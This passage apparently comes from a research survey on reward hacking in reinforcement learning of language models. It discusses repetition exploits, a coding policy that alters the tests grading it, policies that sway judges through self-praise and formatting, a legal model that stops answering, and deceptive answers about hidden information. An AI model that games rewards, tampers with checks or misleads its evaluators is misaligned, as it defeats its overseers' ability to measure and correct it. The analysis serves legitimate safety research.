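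*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports repetition in models trained to compare two answers and write critiques of them. Part of the reward measured how well the critiques matched human-written ones. Late in training, this part of the reward rose, the models' choices became less accurate, and their output filled with identical critiques. If the grader counts duplicates separately, a model with one matching critique and three others can raise its matching share from 25% to 77% by writing the matching one ten times. The researchers responded by telling the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

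### Sharp transitions in earlier work

Sudden falls in true reward had already appeared in smaller reinforcement learning systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. True reward fell with five of the nine. In four of those, it dropped sharply once the policy passed a certain size, and the policy's behaviour changed at the same point.

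In one of the traffic simulations, a policy controls a car merging onto a busy highway. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small policies let the car merge, which slows everyone down a little. Larger policies stop it on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars travel at 27 metres per second when the car merges. If it stops instead and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average speed rises to 28.5. The stopped car counts as a single zero in that average no matter how long it waits, but its wait keeps increasing the average commute.

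Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating a trend would miss such transitions. But their main plots compare separately trained policies of different sizes, so a sharp drop between two sizes doesn't show that either policy got worse suddenly during training. Their rewards were also hand-written formulas, which have no equivalent of a reward model's random errors.

### Where the abruptness comes from

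Some of the abruptness comes from repetition itself. Suppose that after writing a line, a policy writes it again with probability c. On average it will write the line 1/(1 − c) times, which is 10 times at 90%, 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. Each of these tenfold jumps requires about the same change in the log-odds of repeating. If every copy earns reward, the incentive to repeat grows as c rises, until the answer reaches the length limit. This adds to the S-shaped rise in use that any rare, well-rewarded exploit can produce.

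But repetition doesn't always end in collapse. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write stories for a judge that used a fixed list of criteria. The stories became more repetitive and less varied, but their quality levelled off rather than collapsing. The judge gave each story a single grade between 0 and 1, so repeating a phrase could not increase the reward without limit.

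The reward model also affects the timing. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies learned to attempt the problem and then append a different problem with its correct solution, which the reward models gave full marks. With two step-level reward models, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With a model trained to judge only outcomes, training looked healthy until step 400 and then collapsed. Another reward in the same study, based partly on the average score of the steps, led to a gradually over-extended feature instead, under the same kind of training. The policy began to split simple additions into several calculations, and a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later.

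A policy may also try an exploit long before it can make the exploit work. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy*, the policy could alter the tests that graded it, and it tried to do so in many answers from the first training step. Its program usually failed even the altered tests, so tampering brought little reward and became rarer after about 10 steps. From about step 25, tampering returned in a form that worked, and it soon became the dominant behavior. Someone who stopped monitoring at step 20 would have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in two models and five random seeds.

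There is less evidence about the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually compares each answer's reward with a baseline, such as the average for other answers to the same prompt. When Cheng and colleagues calculated this baseline per step, this disadvantaged answers with many steps, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as one enormous step. So the algorithm can create an exploit that the reward model alone would not. They also compared four standard ways of calculating the updates, which performed about equally well for the first 150 training steps. But those runs included known answers, so there was little exploitation for the choice of method to speed up or slow down. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used a very weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and a stronger one might have made the falls in both studies less abrupt.

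### Exploit or unstable training?

Language models can get stuck in loops even when repetition isn't rewarded, and bad updates during reinforcement learning can damage a policy. Some of these collapses may therefore be accidents of training that have little to do with the reward model.

One run by Cheng and colleagues supports this objection. It combined known answers with step scores at double the usual weight. Until training step 360, many wrong answers were long and repetitive, and this did no harm. At step 361, some repetitive answers also had correct final results, so they earned reward. By step 365, accuracy and reward had both collapsed. Giving these answers no credit for correctness hardly helped, because the policy switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition check missed. Reward for repetitive answers seems to have set off the collapse, but the policy ended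 up with less reward than before, whereas a successful exploit would have increased it.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training collapsed quickly when many samples came from the same interaction and shared a long opening. Using one sample per interaction fixed the problem without changing the reward. The project also had a real exploit, in which the policy praised its own output to sway a judge.

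The direction of the proxy reward is therefore the easiest evidence to check. It rose during the collapses that Zhang and colleagues and Rentschler and Roberts describe, as it must when a policy is exploiting the reward, and fell in the five-update collapse. Whether a policy recovers is less informative. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a reward for longer reasoning led policies to pad their reasoning with blank lines or identical steps. Training then collapsed permanently, but the useless answers still earned the maximum reward.

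Repeating a run with another random seed doesn't settle the question either. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines collapse as very short reasoning combined with accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps or more. Of two runs with the same reward, which favoured short correct answers, one stayed at 84.4% accuracy and the other collapsed midway. The difference suggests instability, but it could also mean that only one policy happened to find an exploit.

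Changing only the reward is a stronger test. Zhang and colleagues did this when they replaced PRM with CRM. So did *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), where the reward was self-certainty, a measure of how confidently a model predicts each next word. Answers suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed when a frozen copy of the initial policy supplied the score, but training stayed stable when the current policy supplied it. Both runs used the same algorithm, so the frozen scorer must have caused the collapse.

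Scoring with the current policy isn't a reliable cure, though. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on two other models in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy fell to zero. On programming problems, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that rewards for certainty cut answers from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer within 100 training steps. Repetition rose from 0.001 to as much as 0.030, while a comparison run without these rewards ended at 0.002. Most of the damage in those runs probably came from the missing reasoning, since even 0.030 is low.

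Ruling out one technical cause of a collapse is weaker evidence that the reward caused it than changing the reward would be. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's training reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The collapse recurred after the length limit was doubled, and the paper concludes that the reward's structure caused it. The steady reward supports that conclusion, but the failed fix shows only that the length limit wasn't the cause.

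The most direct test, which requires no training, is to delete the repeated text and score the answer again, as with the 2020 summaries. When the reward is a sum of positive scores, the total will almost certainly fall, because each deleted line removes its points. The test would be more informative for the self-graded solutions, where nobody has shown how much the stock justifications and the repeated final answer each contributed to the "Yes".

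## Hedging, apologising and declining to answer

Some exploits are harder to notice than looping mathematics answers because the text stays fluent and on topic. A quick reading can miss them, and a repetition score looks normal. For example, a policy may learn to apologise, hedge, or discuss a question at length without answering it. Each of these is sometimes the right response, which makes it harder to tell whether the policy is exploiting the reward model.

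### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the policy to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Instead of a learned reward model they used a formula, which deliberately ignored whether the answer was right:

proxy reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

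They measured each quantity in standard deviations from the initial policy's average and capped it at three in either direction.

On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The trained policy lost 141 correct answers and gained 4. Most of the lost answers were missing rather than wrong, as the share of all responses with a readable final answer fell from 90% to 11%. Citations per response rose from 0.06 to 0.61, legal terms per response from 0.09 to 1.08, and average length from 107 words to 193.

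One question was about a contract clause that sets out what happens if part of the contract is unlawful. Before training, the policy correctly replied "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words that explained that the rest of the contract stays in force and called this a "widely accepted principle in contract law", but never answered the question. The response contains no citations and none of the rewarded legal terms, so a search for jargon would have missed it. The training log printed only the first 500 characters of each response, so it didn't show that the answer was missing from the end.

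Sahoo and Shenk prove that under this reward, a policy that never commits to an answer scores at least as high as any other policy whose text has the same surface features. This shows only that the reward doesn't penalize declining to answer. Ending a long explanation with "Answer: Yes" raises the score by about 0.009 points, going by the paper's figures, because it adds two words.

The limit of 256 tokens per response was probably the deciding factor. The reward for length grows up to about 308 words, but 256 tokens held only about 193. The reward therefore favoured writing until the limit cut the response off, even though the answer was supposed to come last. Average length grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to exactly 256 at the end of training, so every response in the final batch must have hit the limit.

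In an earlier abstract, Sahoo and Shenk wrote that the model "learns to stall". In the full paper, they say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or whether the length limit cut its answers off. Running the trained policy with a larger limit would settle this.

If the limit is to blame, the failure combines two of the explanations. Length increased gradually, as an over-extended feature does, but the answer to each question disappeared all at once, when the text no longer fitted. The extra 86 words added only about 0.4 points, while the proxy reward rose by roughly 2. Length would therefore have caused the failure despite being a minor source of reward, although longer text also left more room for citations.

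The policy doesn't seem to have become more selective about which questions to answer. Of the 35 questions it still answered, it got 23 right (66%), compared with 56% before training. The initial policy's success rates on the same tasks would give 20 or 21 correct answers. On a smaller held-out set, it answered only five questions and got one right. These results come from a single training run.

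### A suspiciously small KL divergence

The decline began early. Sahoo and Shenk used the smaller set, of 84 questions, to test three checkpoints from the first tenth of training. The last column below converts each checkpoint's KL divergence to a total per response, assuming that the logged figure is an average per token and that responses had 136 to 256 tokens.

| Training step | Accuracy | Proxy reward | Logged KL divergence | Possible total per response (nats) |
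|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50.0% | −0.350 | 0.00093 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 30 | 44.0% | −0.342 | 0.00198 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 45 | 33.3% | −0.088 | 0.00725 | 1.0 to 1.9 |

If the logged KL figures were totals, they would be hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(K/2). Accuracy could then differ from the initial policy's by at most 6 percentage points at step 45 and 2 points at step 15, so it could fall by at most 8 points between those steps. Measured accuracy fell by 17 points, or 14 questions. Chance could account for the difference in a set this small, but it is more likely that the figures are not totals.

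The training algorithm, GRPO, normally estimates KL divergence token by token. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a common implementation, gives the estimate for each token as

q − log q − 1

where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. The training objective then averages over tokens. Sahoo and Shenk don't name their software or the unit, so the conversion in the table remains an inference. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* states outright that its own KL divergence is a per-token average, and such figures aren't comparable with the totals in the 2022 curves.

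A total of one to two nats corresponds to best-of-n with about 6 to 17 samples. That is still light optimization, but the legal policy's accuracy does not rise at first, presumably because nothing in its reward tracked correctness.

### A reward for apologies

A learned reward model can acquire a similar defect by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes one that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this persistently until training collapsed. The paper illustrates this case but gives no counts, so it's unclear how many answers contained apologies or whether those answers also helped the user.

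The same paper compares the internal states that exploiting and normal answers produce. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers sorted the policy's answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward and eight that didn't. They ran the answers through Llama 3 8B, averaged its last-layer activity over each answer's tokens, and calculated the cosine similarity between these averages, where 1 means that two point the same way. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers, 0.75 among normal answers, and 0.45 between the two groups.

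The two groups differ, but this is weak evidence of a shared exploit. Each comparison uses sixteen answers to the same prompt, whereas an exploit should make answers to unrelated prompts alike. The last layer also reflects the words in the text, so apologies would differ from direct answers even if no reward had encouraged them. And the exploiting answers resembled each other less than the normal ones did, which a single rigid template would not produce.

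### "Unfortunately"

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained policies on prompts that contained information someone might want to hide, such as a data breach. A lie detector sent some answers to a simulated careful labeller, who preferred the truth, and the rest to a simulated careless labeller, who preferred lies. They trained reward models on the resulting preferences and optimized policies against them, then used GPT-4o to look for templates in the policies' answers.

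The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". "Nearly all" is the paper's wording, not a count, and GPT-4o's summary uses the word "frequently".

Many of these answers were truthful. One described the significant challenges facing a sustainability programme and included the figure the user needed, that only 30% of clinics had fully adopted the new practices. "Unfortunately" is a natural way to begin an honest reply to a prompt full of bad news. The policy may have learned the word as a shortcut to reward, as Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest, but the word itself did little harm.

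The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a less conspicuous habit than the small Qwen model, but its answers were worse. It tended to end by offering more information. In one case, a legal document had gone missing before an audit, and the policy assured a lawyer that all the evidence was reliable and safely archived, then added, "Would you like more details?" GPT-4o rated the Llama model's templates and text artefacts at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly milder than the small Qwen model's 0.30, so judging the two models by visible patterns alone would have made the Llama model look slightly better.

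OpenAI had a similar problem with goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of them rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. These counts showed where the mentions were concentrated, but OpenAI needed another comparison to find the cause. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored answers with creature words above otherwise similar answers without them. OpenAI removed that signal and filtered the training data, according to its post *Where the goblins came from*.

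A goblin metaphor may be tiresome without making an answer less correct or useful. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call the amplification of superficial traits the most common form of reward hacking, and describe these traits as correlating with high scores without causing success at the task. Counting how often a trait appears can't establish that it doesn't cause success. At least for an opening word or a stock sentence, this can be tested by deleting it and comparing both reward and quality with the original. Deleting a refusal would leave almost nothing, so it is more useful to compare the refusal with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt.

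### When declining helps one prompt and hurts another

Some questions shouldn't get a confident answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues argue in *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning* that legal AI systems must abstain when they lack enough information. A policy that declines more often may therefore improve on some prompts and get worse on others, and the average can hide both changes.

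In the legal study, Sahoo and Shenk tracked both accuracy and a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The score stayed near zero during training while accuracy collapsed. Their results by task, with 20 questions per task, show how this could happen.

| Task | Right / wrong / no answer, before | Right / wrong / no answer, after | Average score, before and after |
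|---|---|---|---|
| Federal jurisdiction, first version | 17 / 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 18 | 0.70 → 0.10 |
| Telemarketing rules | 13 / 5 / 2 | 1 / 0 / 19 | 0.40 → 0.05 |
| Federal jurisdiction, fifth version | 5 / 10 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 20 | −0.25 → 0.00 |
| A protective clause in loan agreements | 4 / 15 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 19 | −0.55 → −0.05 |
| All 16 tasks | 160 / 128 / 32 | 23 / 12 / 285 | 0.10 → 0.03 |

The initial policy was good at the first task and bad at the last, but the trained policy declined almost everything in both. Declining therefore lowered its score on the first task and raised it on the last. Scores fell on ten tasks, rose on five and didn't change on one, so the average fell by only 0.07. Someone who saw only that average would hardly suspect that the policy had stopped answering.

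Which measure is fairer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a mistaken legal opinion does as much harm as a correct one does good, the trained policy was on average only slightly worse than the initial one. But it had not learned when to decline, and users whose questions the initial policy could answer lost nearly all of that benefit. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in a visual reward model for robots, where aggregate measurements hid poor performance on the cases that optimization made more common.

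### How to read samples

The sample should be random, and people should read each answer to the end. A pattern that occurs in 5% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 59, but only a one-in-three chance in a sample of eight. If the eight 2020 summaries were a random draw, finding a template in all of them would imply that at least about two-thirds of the policy's summaries contained it. If the researchers had picked them for their strangeness, they would be weak evidence of how often the template occurred.

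A large enough sample of text will always contain some coincidental patterns, so readers should look for patterns in one sample and count them in a fresh one, using the initial policy's answers to the same prompts as a baseline. If a phrase appears in 20 of 100 optimized answers and 5 of 100 initial ones, the difference is 15 percentage points, give or take 9 (a 95% interval, treating the two samples as independent). Answers to the same prompt tend to share wording, so the error bars should come from resampling prompts instead of single answers.

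In the legal study, an automatic search of 84 trained responses found 12 case names, five of which were "Boxx v. Long". Sahoo and Shenk point out that this repetition suggests a memorised string. All 12 names passed a format check, but neither that check nor the count can show whether the cases exist. That requires a search of a case database.

A reader judging quality should see the initial and optimized answers to each prompt in random order, without the proxy rewards or policy names. Each prompt then serves as its own control. In the legal study, 145 questions changed between right and not right, 141 in one direction and 4 in the other. If training had made no difference, about half should have changed each way, and a split this uneven would be practically impossible.

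Blinding is limited here because a reader who has seen ten answers begin with "Unfortunately" will recognize another. Showing some readers the version with the opening and others the version without it would reduce this problem.

Labelling instructions also affect the measured rate of deception, especially for evasive text. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under two sets of instructions. When GPT-4o simply chose between truthful and deceptive, it labelled 23.5% of the answers deceptive. Under stricter instructions, which also covered deflections and partial disclosures, it labelled 30.0% deceptive. A person then labelled the 81 answers, from this model and two trained ones, on which the two sets of instructions gave different results. The person saw the answers in shuffled order, without the model names or earlier labels.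 The person's labels matched those from the stricter instructions more closely, by the widest margin for the policy after reinforcement learning, which often left things out.

Language-model judges can read far more answers than people can, but they also need checking. On 50 randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o agreed with a person 86% of the time (95% interval 76% to 94%). That check used answers from the dataset, and a policy trained against a judge may find a style that misleads the judge much more often. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge seemed to jump from about 5% to 95% accuracy on factual questions. The policy had adopted a layout of headings, bullets and bold type, and only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer.

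Before seeing any responses, readers should sort the prompts into those that deserve an answer and those that deserve a refusal. They can then count wrongful refusals and wrongful answers separately. Small groups give only rough figures. For example, 10 refusals among 20 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.
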